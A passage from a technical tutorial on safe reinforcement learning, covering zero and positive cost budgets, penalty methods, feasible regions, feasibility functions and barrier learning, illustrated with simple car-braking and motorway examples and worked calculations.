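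Discounting makes no difference either. The discounted cost is Σₜ γᵗ P(cₜ = 1). Every weight γᵗ is positive and no probability is negative, so the sum is zero only if the probability of a violation is zero at every step. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to justify a constraint on discounted cost where they want no violations. Castellano and colleagues use it to turn their almost-sure constraint back into an ordinary limit on an expected sum, which Altman's theory already covers.

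When the budget is zero, the scale of the cost also stops mattering. The total is zero exactly when no violation happens, whether a violation costs 1, 7 or a graded amount that depends on the gap. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how a second on the hard shoulder compares with a cut-in, or whether five seconds there count as five violations or fifty. Those choices matter under a positive budget, where doubling the cost halves the number of violations allowed. All of this requires that no cost is negative, because a negative cost could offset a violation.

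It is also easier to show that a choice violates a zero budget than a nonzero one. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that sorts slot machines into safe and unsafe ones by observing whether each pull causes damage. At zero tolerance, the agent can discard a machine the first time it causes damage and will never discard a safe one. At a tolerance of 1%, one damaging pull is only weak evidence that the machine exceeds it. The agent has to pull each machine repeatedly and apply a statistical test, which sometimes discards an acceptable machine and is inconclusive for machines just under the tolerance.

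A clean record is much weaker evidence of safety than a violation is of danger. If each pull of a slot machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing damage, the first damage takes 1,000 pulls on average to appear, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000 pulls. A driving policy with the same chance of a violation on each drive is equally likely to complete 1,000 drives without one.

A budget of zero may be impossible to meet. Ganai and colleagues point out that in a random environment, even the safest policy often has some chance of a violation. Whether any policy can meet the budget has to be calculated separately.

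### Ending the episode at the first violation

When the budget is positive, the designer can make the expected count equal the probability of any violation by ending each training episode at the first violation. The count N is then either 0 or 1, so E[N] = P(N = 1). The car with twenty violations in 1 drive out of 400 now has an expected count of 1/400 = 0.0025, which is its chance of a drive with any violation. A discount factor would still give later violations less weight, so the designer has to leave it out of the cost.

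Ending the episode at a violation also changes the total reward the agent can collect. In the motorway example, the agent earned 9.3 for cutting in and 7.5 for staying behind the lorry. If cutting in ends the episode, the agent collects 0.75 for that second and nothing afterwards, so it keeps its lane even without a constraint. If the reward is instead −1 for each second until the car arrives, a common way to encourage speed, a car 100 seconds from its destination can avoid almost 100 points of penalty by breaking a rule immediately. The agent also never practises recovering from a violation, such as getting back off the hard shoulder.

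Both problems go away if the state records whether a violation has already happened. The drive continues, and only the first violation costs 1. Another option is to learn the probability directly. Ganai and colleagues write φ(s) for the probability of a violation now or later under a given policy, and show that it obeys a recursion much like the Bellman equation:

φ(s) = max( 1[s is a violation], E[φ(s′)] )

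Suppose the current state breaks no rule. With probability 0.9 the next state carries a 1% risk of a later violation, and with probability 0.1 it carries a 20% risk. Then φ(s) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029. Twenty violations in a row count no more than a single violation, because φ never exceeds 1.

### When a large penalty is enough

For a budget of zero, there is a good argument that a large penalty p for each violation can replace the constraint. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that a finite penalty is enough under certain conditions. In slightly simplified form, the argument has four premises:

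1. The car starts in a feasible state, so some policy keeps the rules at every future step.
2. The outcome of each action is certain.
3. Rewards are bounded. From any feasible state, the agent can earn a return of at least V_min without breaking a rule, and no behaviour earns more than V_max before penalties.
4. If the car leaves the feasible region, a violation follows within T steps, whatever the agent does.

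By the first and third premises, the agent can always stay in the feasible region and earn at least V_min. By the second and fourth, an action that leaves the region is certain to incur the penalty, discounted by at most γᵀ. Leaving is therefore worth no more than V_max − γᵀp, and staying is better whenever

p > (V_max − V_min)/γᵀ

The agent incurs no penalty while it follows the rules, so p does not affect its choice among policies that follow them. It will pick the one with the highest return, which is the solution to the constrained problem. Any larger penalty gives the same result. Massiani and colleagues prove this for failures that end the run, and note that it extends to other failures with a higher penalty.

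The required penalty depends heavily on how long after a mistake the violation can occur. Suppose the car can always hold 90 km/h within the rules and never exceeds 120 km/h. With a discount factor of 0.9, V_min is 7.5 and V_max is 10. If the violation is immediate, any penalty above the difference of 2.5 is enough. If it can come as late as 50 steps after the mistake, the penalty has to exceed 2.5/0.9⁵⁰, or about 485. A discount factor of 0.99 raises the possible gain, V_max − V_min, to 25, but the penalty only has to exceed about 41 because the agent gives more weight to what happens 50 steps ahead.

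The first assumption to fail on a real road is that outcomes are certain. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point and carries a 0.001 chance of a violation. If the penalty for a violation is p, the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.001p to the agent, so p has to exceed 1,000 to deter it. More generally, a shortcut that gains g with a violation probability of q calls for a penalty above g/q. With finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest nonzero risk, so some finite penalty deters every risky shortcut. But if the risk falls smoothly towards zero as the gap between two cars grows, then for any penalty there may be a gap at which the agent still finds the risk worth taking.

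This also limits the result from Lin and Brown in the previous section, where any penalty above 120 ranks every clean one-minute drive above every drive with a violation. That ranking compares finished drives, but an agent deciding whether to take the shortcut has to weigh probabilities. With a penalty of 121, the expected loss is only 0.121 points, so the agent takes the shortcut.

Very large penalties make learning harder. With p = 2,000, the shortcut is worth 1 − 2 = −1 on average, so the agent should avoid it. But in 100 attempts, there is a 90% chance that no violation happens, in which case the agent concludes that the shortcut is worth +1. When a violation does happen, a single update with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate by 200. Individual outcomes have a standard deviation of about 63, so estimating the average to within about half a point takes around 16,000 attempts.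 A neural network that gives similar states similar values may also lower its estimates for permitted lane changes in similar states.

Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, though designers can rarely compute it. Still, they cite a benchmark on simulated robot tasks in which penalty methods met the constraints and outperformed a well-known algorithm built for constrained problems.

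The exact equivalence also fails if the algorithm gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, as many do to encourage exploration. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty then reduces the probability of unsafe behavior to any chosen small δ, but not to zero. In a single choice between a permitted action worth 0 and a forbidden one worth 1 minus the penalty p, such an agent typically picks the forbidden action with probability 1/(1 + exp((p − 1)/α)), where α is the weight of the bonus. With α = 1, this is 1.8% for p = 5 and 0.012% for p = 10.

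A multiplier doesn't avoid these difficulties. With d = 0, the update from the first section becomes λ ← λ + β Jc(π). Because the cost is never negative, the multiplier acts as a penalty that grows until violations stop and can't decrease if it overshoots.

The penalty argument does not hold when the budget is positive. In the motorway example with a budget of 0.1, the right mixture of actions was optimal only at a multiplier of 1.8, and even then always cutting in scores just as well. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds that when two tasks have the same constraints but different rewards, there may be no single penalty function that gives the right policy for both.

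### Choosing the budget

A zero budget suits rules that the agent can always keep by its own choice, and whose violation is too serious for any gain in speed to justify. Examples are not moving onto the hard shoulder without an emergency and not cutting in front of a faster car. Ganai and colleagues argue that a positive budget is unsuitable for avoiding collisions, because it permits some collisions on average and someone has to tune it. But other drivers can also cause collisions. If no policy can rule collisions out, it is better to end the episode when one occurs and limit the probability directly than to set a zero budget that the car cannot meet.

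A positive budget suits rules about how long or how often something happens, particularly when others can cause the car to violate them. For example, a rule may require the car to stay at least 30 m behind the vehicle ahead. If another driver pulls into the gap, the car violates the rule through no action of its own. A budget of 2% of steps gives it 12 seconds in a ten-minute drive to drop back. Alternatively, the designer can rewrite the rule to forbid only failing to slow down when the gap is too short. The car can always comply with that rule, so a zero budget works.

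Lindner and colleagues use positive budgets in a driving simulator in which a car must cross a four-way intersection. Their constraints cover speed, distance to other vehicles, crashes and leaving the road, and each limits a discounted total cost. When the cost is binary, this limit sets the fraction of steps that can be violations, with early steps counting more. With a discount factor of 0.9, a car in violation at every step has a total cost of 10, so a budget of 0.2 allows violations in 2% of steps. Such a limit is reasonable for speeding or close following, but harder to defend for crashes, because a single crash late in the drive could fit within it.

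Even where a fraction is the right measure, an average over drives can hide large differences between them. A fleet of 100 cars meets the 2% limit if 98 never follow too closely and two always do. If the designer wants every drive to stay under 2%, the constraint has to hold almost surely, and the state has to include the remaining budget. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes a compromise that limits the probability of the total cost exceeding a threshold. For ten-minute drives, for example, the constraint could allow more than 12 seconds of close following in at most one drive out of 100.

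The designer must also decide whether the budget covers training. According to the survey by Wachi and colleagues, methods that limit a total cost usually aim to meet the limit only after training, whereas methods that impose a certain limit at every step typically try to meet it during training as well. Violations in a simulator harm nobody, but if a car learns on public roads, a zero budget that applies only to the finished policy would still allow violations during training.

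According to the survey, stricter constraints usually make the agent safer but lower its reward, which is a reason to set a separate budget for each rule. The motorway car can have a budget of zero for cutting in and 2% for close following. The algorithm by Ganai and colleagues can handle such a mixture while prioritizing the hard constraints.

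## Feasibility and how to compute it

A zero budget can be met only from states where some policy can keep the rules forever. The binary cost alone doesn't identify these states, because it labels one step at a time. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a fast car close to an obstacle. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes are too weak to prevent a crash, whatever the driver does.

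### A permitted action now, and one at every later step

A small model is enough to show the problem. A car is g cells away from an obstacle and travels v cells per step, so its state is (g, v). At each step it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes v by −1, 0 or +1, and then it moves at its new speed. Speeds range from 0 to 4. A distance of 0 or less is a violation, so c is 1 for every action when g ≤ 0, and 0 for every action otherwise. (A negative g measures how far the car would have overrun the obstacle.)

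A car that brakes fully from speed v moves v − 1 cells in the first step, v − 2 in the second, and so on until it stops. In total it covers

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells

A car at speed 4 needs 6 cells to stop. A car at (7, 4) can therefore stop one cell short of the obstacle, while a car at (6, 4) hits it even with full braking. Neither car has incurred any cost yet, and every action is permitted in both states.

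At (7, 4), holding speed has an immediate cost of 0, but it takes the car to (3, 4), where stopping needs 6 cells and only 3 remain. One step later the car is at distance 0 at best. Braking at (7, 4) leads to (4, 3). Stopping from speed 3 takes 3 cells, so the car comes to rest at distance 1. An action mask built from the binary cost alone would leave both actions available at (7, 4), and an agent rewarded for speed would hold its speed, making a crash certain.

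A state s is feasible if there is a policy under which

P( c(sₜ,aₜ) = 0 for all t ≥ 0 | s₀ = s ) = 1

A policy is feasible in s if it satisfies this condition itself. The feasible region X* is the set of all feasible states. Each policy π also has its own region X(π), the set of states where π is feasible. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines both regions and notes that X(π) is always a subset of X*. In the braking model, X* consists of the states with g > v(v − 1)/2. The policy "always brake" is feasible in all of them, but "never change speed" is feasible only when the car is already stationary.

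Yu and colleagues and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) use "feasible" more loosely. They call a policy feasible if there is at least one state from which it keeps the rules, so the policy "never change speed" would qualify.

Bertsekas (1972) posed this question before the current vocabulary existed, asking in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* when feedback control can force an uncertain system to stay in a given region forever. Control theorists call the largest such region the maximal controlled invariant set. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) matches this set with the viability kernel of viability theory and the winning region of a safety game, and calls the remaining states the losing set.

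### The deletion algorithm

If there are finitely many states and actions, and it is known which states can follow which actions, a computer can find the feasible region exactly:

1. Start with X₀, the set of all states that have at least one permitted action.
2. Delete from Xₖ every state in which no permitted action keeps all possible successors in Xₖ. The states that remain form Xₖ₊₁.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

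In symbols, step 2 is

Xₖ₊₁ = { s ∈ Xₖ : for some a, c(s,a) = 0 and s′ ∈ Xₖ whenever P(s′|s,a) > 0 }

The table gives the smallest distance that remains in the set at each speed in the braking model.

| Set | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₀ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| X₃ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| X₄ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

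The first round deletes (1, 2), because even a braking car would be at distance 0 one step later. The second round deletes (3, 3), whose best successor is (1, 2), and the third deletes (6, 4), whose best successor is (3, 3). The fourth round deletes nothing, and the last row matches the formula v(v − 1)/2 + 1. *GenSys* (2021), which describes a tool for computing controllers, proves by induction that each Xₖ contains exactly the states from which the controller can keep the rules for at least k more steps. A car at (6, 4) lasts two more steps and crashes in the third, so (6, 4) is in X₂ but not in X₃.

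Every round except the last deletes at least one state, so with n states the algorithm ends after at most n + 1 rounds.

Every state in the final set is feasible because it has at least one action that passed the last check. Such an action is permitted, and all its possible successors are in the final set. A policy that starts in the set and always takes such an action therefore stays in the set and never breaks a rule.

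The algorithm never deletes a feasible state. If s is feasible, some policy is certain to keep the rules from s. Any action that policy may take in s is permitted, so s is in X₀. Any state that can follow is also feasible, since otherwise the policy could break a rule from there. So every feasible state has a permitted action whose possible successors are all feasible. Suppose some round were the first to delete a feasible state. All feasible states, including those successors, would still be in the set at the start of that round, so the state would pass the check and stay in the set. The final set is therefore X*.

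The choices in the proof depend only on the current state, so an agent with a zero budget needs no memory to keep the rules. *Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010) quotes the same result for safety games, in which an opponent picks the worst possible outcome of each action. Often several actions pass the last check. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) returns all of them, which gives the controller as much choice as the rules allow. At (11, 4), for example, both braking and holding pass, because holding leads to (7, 4), which is still feasible. At (7, 4), only braking passes. An action mask built from the list of passing actions keeps the agent in the feasible region while it seeks reward. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) describes a variant that works on state-action pairs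 throughout and so produces this list directly.

The check in step 2 does not depend on how likely a successor is. Suppose the brakes sometimes fail for a step, leaving the car's speed unchanged. A car at speed 1 and distance 10 then crashes if the brakes fail ten times in a row. The algorithm deletes this state, along with every other state in which the car is moving, whether the brakes fail once in a hundred steps or once in a billion. The designer has to decide which outcomes count as possible, including what other drivers might do on a motorway.

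If there are infinitely many states, the algorithm may run forever. The column for speed 4 settles after three rounds, and in general speed v takes v − 1 rounds, so if the car had no top speed, every round would delete more states. *Maximal Invariant Set Computation and Design for Markov Chains* (2019) warns that stopping after t rounds leaves a set that is too large and guarantees the constraints only for the next t steps. An engineer who stops early would therefore treat some unsafe states as safe.

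In the braking model, any state with more distance or less speed than a feasible state is also feasible, so the five numbers in the last row of the table are enough to describe the whole feasible region. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) describes an algorithm for systems with this property that stores only the states on the boundary. When one of these states fails the check, the algorithm replaces it with its neighbours further inside the region.

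### Three feasibility functions

The deletion algorithm produces a list of states. A feasibility function F gives the same information as a number that is zero or below exactly on the feasible region. The 2026 tutorial by Yang and colleagues presents three such functions that obey Bellman equations. In the versions below, each action has a certain outcome, s′ is the next state, and the cost c(s) depends on the state alone, as in the braking model.

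The discounted violation sum adds up all future costs under the policy that keeps the sum lowest:

F(s) = c(s) + γ minₐ F(s′)

The worst future margin uses the signed margin h from the section on binary costs, which is positive during a violation. It is the largest margin that occurs at any time under the policy that keeps this largest value lowest. The name for this approach is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability:

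F(s) = max{ h(s), minₐ F(s′) }

The constraint decay function is γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation under the policy that delays it longest. If there is never a violation, N is infinite and the function is 0:

F(s) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) γ minₐ F(s′)

Each function also has a version for a fixed policy π, which uses the policy's action instead of taking the minimum over actions. This version is zero or below on X(π) and positive everywhere else.

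At (6, 4), the best policy under all three is to brake fully, which takes the car through (3, 3) and (1, 2) to (0, 1), where it hits the obstacle. With γ = 0.9, the values follow from working backwards along this path:

- The discounted violation sum is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 at the obstacle, because the car can't reverse and is in violation at every later step. One step earlier it is 9, then 8.1, and at (6, 4) it is 7.29.
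- With the margin h = 1 − g, which is 1 at distance 0 and at most 0 at any larger distance, the margins along the path are −5, −2, 0 and 1. The largest is 1, so F(6, 4) = 1.
- The first violation is three steps away, so the constraint decay function is 0.9³ = 0.729.

The table adds three other states at speed 4 and a column that uses the binary cost c instead of the margin h in the worst-margin equation.

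| State | Violation sum | Worst margin | Worst margin with binary signal | Constraint decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 4) | 0 | −13 | 0 | 0 |
| (7, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 4) | 7.29 | 1 | 1 | 0.729 |
| (1, 4) | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.9 |

With the binary signal, the second function still separates feasible from infeasible states but gives no other information. It loses the −13 at (20, 4), which means the car has 13 cells more than it needs, and the 6 at (1, 4), which means the car will overrun the obstacle by 5 cells. It also gives the agent no reason to brake when a crash is unavoidable. With the margin, braking at (6, 4) leads to a worst value of 1 and holding speed to a worst value of 5, so the agent brakes. With the binary signal, both actions lead to 1. The other two functions need only the binary cost and still make braking the better choice, because it delays the crash by a step.

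The worst-margin equation has another weakness. Setting F to 100 everywhere also satisfies it, as long as no margin exceeds 100, so a computer that starts from a bad guess may never reach the right answer. The equations for the other two functions have only one solution each, because the discount factor shrinks any error at every round. The tutorial therefore trains with a discounted version of the worst margin, which it takes from work by Fisac and colleagues (2019). For the best policy, this version reads

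F(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), minₐ F(s′) }

This version has a single solution, which approaches the true worst margin as γ approaches 1. With a smaller γ, it can be wrong about which states are feasible, because the first term lowers the value when the car is currently far from the obstacle. At (6, 4), the value is 0.90 for γ = 0.99 and 0.05 for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.85 it is −0.39, which wrongly marks the state as feasible.

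Replacing h with the binary cost c in the discounted equation gives F = 1 where c = 1 and F = γ minₐ F(s′) where c = 0, which is the constraint decay function. An infeasible state is never classified as feasible, because γ^N is positive for any finite number of steps N to the violation. But with γ = 0.9, a violation 50 steps away gives F ≈ 0.005, which is hard to distinguish from zero when a neural network estimates F from data.

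A feasibility function can also guide the search for a policy that collects reward. In 2023, Yang and colleagues proposed an algorithm that repeatedly computes the value function and the feasibility function of its current policy π, then updates the policy. Outside the feasible region X(π), the new policy chooses the action that minimizes the feasibility function. Inside X(π), it chooses the most rewarding action among those that keep the agent in X(π). For finite, deterministic problems, they prove that the region never shrinks, that the value inside it never falls, and that both converge to their optima.

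Suppose the algorithm uses the constraint decay function in the braking model with distances up to 10. It starts from the policy "never change speed" and keeps the old action whenever two are equally good. The initial region contains only states where the car is stationary. After one update, the region contains every feasible state except (4, 3), (7, 4) and (9, 4). At (4, 3), braking and holding speed looked equally good because the old policy would have led to a crash one step after either successor. The second update adds the three missing states.

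### Feasible regions in an emergency-braking test

In the tutorial, researchers at Tsinghua University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon University tested how the choice of constraint changes the region in which a policy is safe. In their simulation, a car approaches a fixed obstacle, chooses its braking force every 0.1 seconds and can decelerate at up to 10 m/s². The reward favours gentle braking. At speed v, the boundary of the feasible region is v²/20 metres from the obstacle, or 5 m at 10 m/s.

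Yang and colleagues distinguish two properties of a state. A state is initially feasible if some policy meets the constraint from that state. The constraint, which the designer imposes during planning or training, may cover only a few steps. A state is endlessly feasible if the constraint can also be met at every later step, whichever allowed policy the agent follows. The largest endlessly feasible region that any constraint can produce is X*. The researchers examined both properties for a controller that plans ten steps ahead, carries out the first action and then replans, and for neural-network policies at different stages of training.

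The simplest constraint required the car to stay clear of the obstacle for the next n steps. With a small n, the planner accepted states from which a crash was already certain. It also braked too late in states from which it could have stopped, just as a planner that checks one step ahead would accept holding speed at (7, 4). The set of states it accepted was therefore larger than X*, and the set from which it stayed clear was smaller. With n = 10, both sets nearly matched X*.

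The second constraint used a control barrier function, B = kv² − distance, and required B to stay at or below zero. With k = 0.5, the constraint requires 50 m of clear road for a car at 10 m/s, which needs only 5 m, so the region is much too small. With k = 0.05, the region is exactly the one given by v²/20. A third type, the safety index, could also match X*, but only with suitable parameters. With poor ones, the controller was safe in only part of the accepted region.

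The last constraint used the worst future margin and produced X* without tuning. It interfered less than the barrier function with k = 0.05. The two describe the same region, but the barrier constraint also limits how fast the car approaches the boundary, by requiring the next value of B to be at most 0.9 times the present one. This allows a car at 10 m/s to hold its speed only if it is at least 15 m away. The worst-margin constraint only requires the next state to be in the region, so the same car can hold its speed until it is 6 m away.

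For the trained policies, the safe region was small after 10 updates and close to X* after 10,000.

The success of the worst-margin constraint in this test depends on the researchers knowing beforehand that full braking is the safest policy, which let them write the function down instead of learning it. Their formula slightly underestimates the stopping distance in their own simulation. The simulated car moves at its old speed during each 0.1-second step, so full braking from 10 m/s covers 0.1 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 5.5 m, not the 5 m the formula gives.

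The state in this test also has only two numbers. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used the traditional method, which computes the function on a grid of states, for systems with at most six dimensions, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The motorway example from the first section has nine continuous quantities: the ego vehicle's speed, and the distance and speed of each of four other vehicles. With 50 values for each quantity and two lanes, the grid has about 4 × 10¹⁵ states, so the agent has to estimate feasibility from experience.

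### Budgets above zero

If the brakes can fail, no moving car can meet a zero budget. With a positive budget, the designer first needs to know how low the cost can go. The answer comes from the ordinary Bellman equation, with cost in place of reward and a minimum in place of the maximum:

V_min(s) = minₐ [ c(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V_min(s′) ]

A policy that meets the budget d from state s exists exactly when V_min(s) ≤ d. If the run ends at the first violation and costs are not discounted, V_min(s) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from s. The table shows V_min for a car at speed 4 whose brakes fail in 1% of steps.

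| Distance | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance of a crash | 3.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.06% |

At distance 7, the brakes have to work four times in a row, so the chance of a crash is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If the brakes fail at speed v, the car travels v extra cells, so a car at distance 11 can survive one failure at any speed. All five states are acceptable if the allowed chance of a crash is 5%, but only distance 11 is acceptable if it is 0.5%.

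With several rules, computing V_min, the lowest achievable cost, for each one separately doesn't show whether a policy can satisfy them all. Suppose the car stuck between a lorry and a barrier, from the section on binary costs, has a single decision to make. It can stay in its lane, which breaks rule 1, or move right, which breaks rule 2. V_min is 0 for each rule on its own, but no policy achieves a cost of 0 on both.

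A linear programme can test all budgets together. The first section mentioned this method for finding the best policy, and it also shows whether there is any policy to find. Its unknowns are the visit frequencies

ρ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

which are the expected discounted numbers of times the agent takes action a in state s. Let μ(s) be the probability that a run starts in s. *Linear programming formulation*, a set of lecture notes, writes out the conditions for one budget. With m budgets they are

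Σₐ ρ(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) ρ(s,a) for every state s′

ρ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

Σₛ,ₐ cᵢ(s,a) ρ(s,a) ≤ dᵢ for every rule i = 1, …, m

The first line requires that the agent be in s′ only if it started there, arrived from another state or stayed. Any frequencies that satisfy the first two lines are those of a policy that takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s,a)/Σ_b ρ(s,b). The third line keeps the expected cost of each rule within its budget. If no frequencies satisfy all three lines, no policy can meet all the budgets. When there are several solutions, the programme selects one with the highest return, Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) ρ(s,a).

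To measure how far budgets are from being achievable, a designer can replace each dᵢ with dᵢ + z and have the programme minimise z instead of maximising the return. The budgets are achievable exactly when the smallest z is zero or below. Otherwise, the smallest z is the amount by which every budget would have to rise.

For drives of a fixed length, *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) uses a separate set of frequencies for each time step and no discounting. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) notes that the frequencies at each step add up to 1, so they are ordinary probabilities. The drawback is that every combination of state, action and time step adds an unknown.

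In the example with the lorry, the frequencies are simply the probabilities of the two actions:

ρ(stay) + ρ(right) = 1, ρ(stay) ≤ d₁, ρ(right) ≤ d₂

These conditions have a solution only if d₁ + d₂ ≥ 1. With budgets of 0.3 each, the smallest z is 0.2, which raises both budgets to 0.5. With budgets of 0.6 each, the car can comply by moving right with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, although always taking the same action would exceed one of them.

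When all budgets are zero, the designer can add the costs and treat the sum as a single rule. No cost is negative, so the expected total of c₁ + … + cₘ is zero only if the expected total of each cost is zero. One run of the deletion algorithm or one feasibility function then covers every rule.

With positive budgets, summing the costs allows violations of one rule to use up the budget of another. Two budgets of 0.6 give a joint budget of 1.2. Always moving right has a total cost of 1, which is within the joint budget, but all of that cost comes from rule 2 and exceeds its own budget of 0.6. A joint budget of 0.6 would protect both rules, since neither cost can exceed the total. But the total here is always 1, so no policy would meet that joint budget, even though some policy meets both separate budgets.

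If a task has both zero and positive budgets, the designer can first run the deletion algorithm on the zero-budget rules, then solve the linear programme over the remaining states and actions. If a positive budget must hold on every drive, not just on average, the designer adds the remaining budget to the state, as in the previous section. Yu and colleagues point out that the designer can then use the worst future margin here too, with the amount overspent as the margin.

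## Estimating feasibility from experience

The deletion algorithm requires the set of states that can follow each action. A learning agent doesn't have this information, and motorway traffic has too many states to list. The agent only observes which state each step led to and whether the step was a violation. Barrier learning makes the same deletions from these observations alone.

### Barrier learning

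Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, introduced the method. After each step the agent receives a damage signal d, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The barrier function B(s,a) is 0 if some policy is certain to avoid damage for ever after action a in state s, and −∞ if no policy is. Since log(1 − d) is 0 for a clean step and −∞ for a violation, the barrier is a sum over time, like a return:

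B(s,a) = max_π E[ Σₜ log(1 − dₜ) ], starting with action a in state s

It obeys its own Bellman equation:

B(s,a) = E[ log(1 − d) + maxₐ′ B(s′,a′) ]

If any possible outcome has the value −∞, the expectation is −∞, however unlikely that outcome is. An outcome with probability zero would contribute zero times −∞, which is undefined. The 2020 paper therefore treats −∞ as the limit of an ever larger penalty, so that impossible outcomes contribute nothing.

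The barrier indicates only whether the probability of damage is zero, which the agent can learn without estimating the probability itself. Suppose the run ends at the first violation, and let q(s,a) be the probability of damage under a given policy. Then q(s,a) = E[d + q(s′,a′)], where a′ is the policy's next action, and the policy's barrier is 0 exactly when q is 0.

The agent starts with B = 0 for every pair and updates it after each step:

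B(s,a) ← B(s,a) + log(1 − d) + maxₐ′ B(s′,a′)

There is no learning rate, and a pair that reaches −∞ stays there. A pair can reach −∞ through damage, or by leading to a state where every action is already at −∞. In the braking model from the previous section, a car at distance 7 and speed 4 can stop in time only if it brakes at once. The agent can discover this in three steps, if damage means arriving at distance 0 or less:

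| State | Action | Next state | Damage | New barrier value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | brake | (0, 3) | 1 | −∞ |
| (3, 4) | hold speed | (−1, 4) | 1 | −∞ |
| (7, 4) | hold speed | (3, 4) | 0 | −∞ |

The last step causes no damage, but it leads to a state with no actions left. If the agent had tried it first, B would have stayed at 0, and the agent would have had to try it again later.

### Learning the barrier without the reward

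To combine the barrier with reward, let Q(s,a) be the expected sum of all discounted rewards and all terms log(1 − d) under some policy. Castellano and colleagues prove that

Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + B(s,a)

where B is the barrier for the same policy. The equation looks odd, because Q already contains the barrier terms. If the policy is certain to avoid damage, B is 0 and the equation holds trivially. Otherwise B is −∞. Bounded rewards with a discount factor below 1 have a finite sum, which can't offset −∞, so both sides are −∞.

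The agent can therefore learn B from the damage signal alone and use ordinary Q-learning to choose among the actions whose barrier is still 0. Changing the reward does not change the barrier, so if the operator of the motorway car decides to save fuel instead of time, the agent has to relearn its Q-values but not which actions are feasible.

### How many samples it needs

For a finite problem with n state-action pairs, Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of samples until the agent has found every infeasible pair:

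E[T] ≤ (L + 1) × (n/ρ) × log(n + 1)

Here ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. The lag L is the longest the agent may have to wait for damage to show after an infeasible action. The proof divides the search into stages and treats each stage as a slot-machine problem like the one in the section on budgets, in which the agent pulls each unsafe machine until it causes damage.

With 100 states and three actions each, the braking model has 300 state-action pairs. Outcomes are certain, so ρ = 1, and the longest lag is four steps, for a car that holds its speed at (10, 4). The bound is about 8,600 samples. Multiplying it by 1 + log(1/δ) gives a number of samples that suffices with probability 1 − δ, which is about 34,000 for 95% probability. If the rarest transition had a probability of 0.001, both sample counts would be a thousand times larger. Castellano and colleagues admit that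 the bound is loose.

They also argue that finding safe actions is much easier than finding the best ones. A standard bound for learning a nearly optimal policy has the factor 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), where ε is the permitted loss of return. Their bound for learning the barrier has (L + 1)/ρ instead. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 1, the standard factor is a million. But if the rarest dangerous outcome happens once in a billion tries, the barrier's bound is larger.

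The theorem also assumes that the agent can sample any pair. A simulator allows this, but testing a real car 3 m behind a lorry at full speed would be too dangerous. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn the barrier without causing damage, but they show that the expected number of steps it spends on infeasible pairs is finite.

### An experiment with a simulated robot

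Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a robot that moves at constant speed through a square room, 5 m wide, with an obstacle in the middle. Hitting the obstacle or a wall counts as damage. They divided the robot's position into 21 × 21 cells and used eight headings and eight actions, giving 28,224 state-action pairs. To learn the barrier, the robot started each episode in a random state and chose random actions among those whose barrier value was still 0. An episode ended at the first collision or after 100 steps.

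After two million such episodes, the robot had to learn to reach a goal in one corner. After 20,000 episodes of this second task, it reached the goal without a collision in all 100 test runs. A standard Q-learning agent, which had no barrier but was penalised 100 points for a collision, did so in 49. The figures were the same after 50,000 episodes. The robot with the barrier also usually needed fewer steps.

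The comparison leaves out the episodes used to learn the barrier, which were 40 times as many as in the longer of the two training periods. It shows how useful a finished barrier is, but not that learning one first saves time overall. Learning a barrier first makes more sense if the robot will later have many different goals in the same room.

The robot with the barrier also stayed farther from the obstacle than the standard agent did, probably because of the grid. Each cell is about 24 cm wide, and a single collision from anywhere in the cell rules out that action, at that heading, for the whole cell.

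### Budgets of k violations

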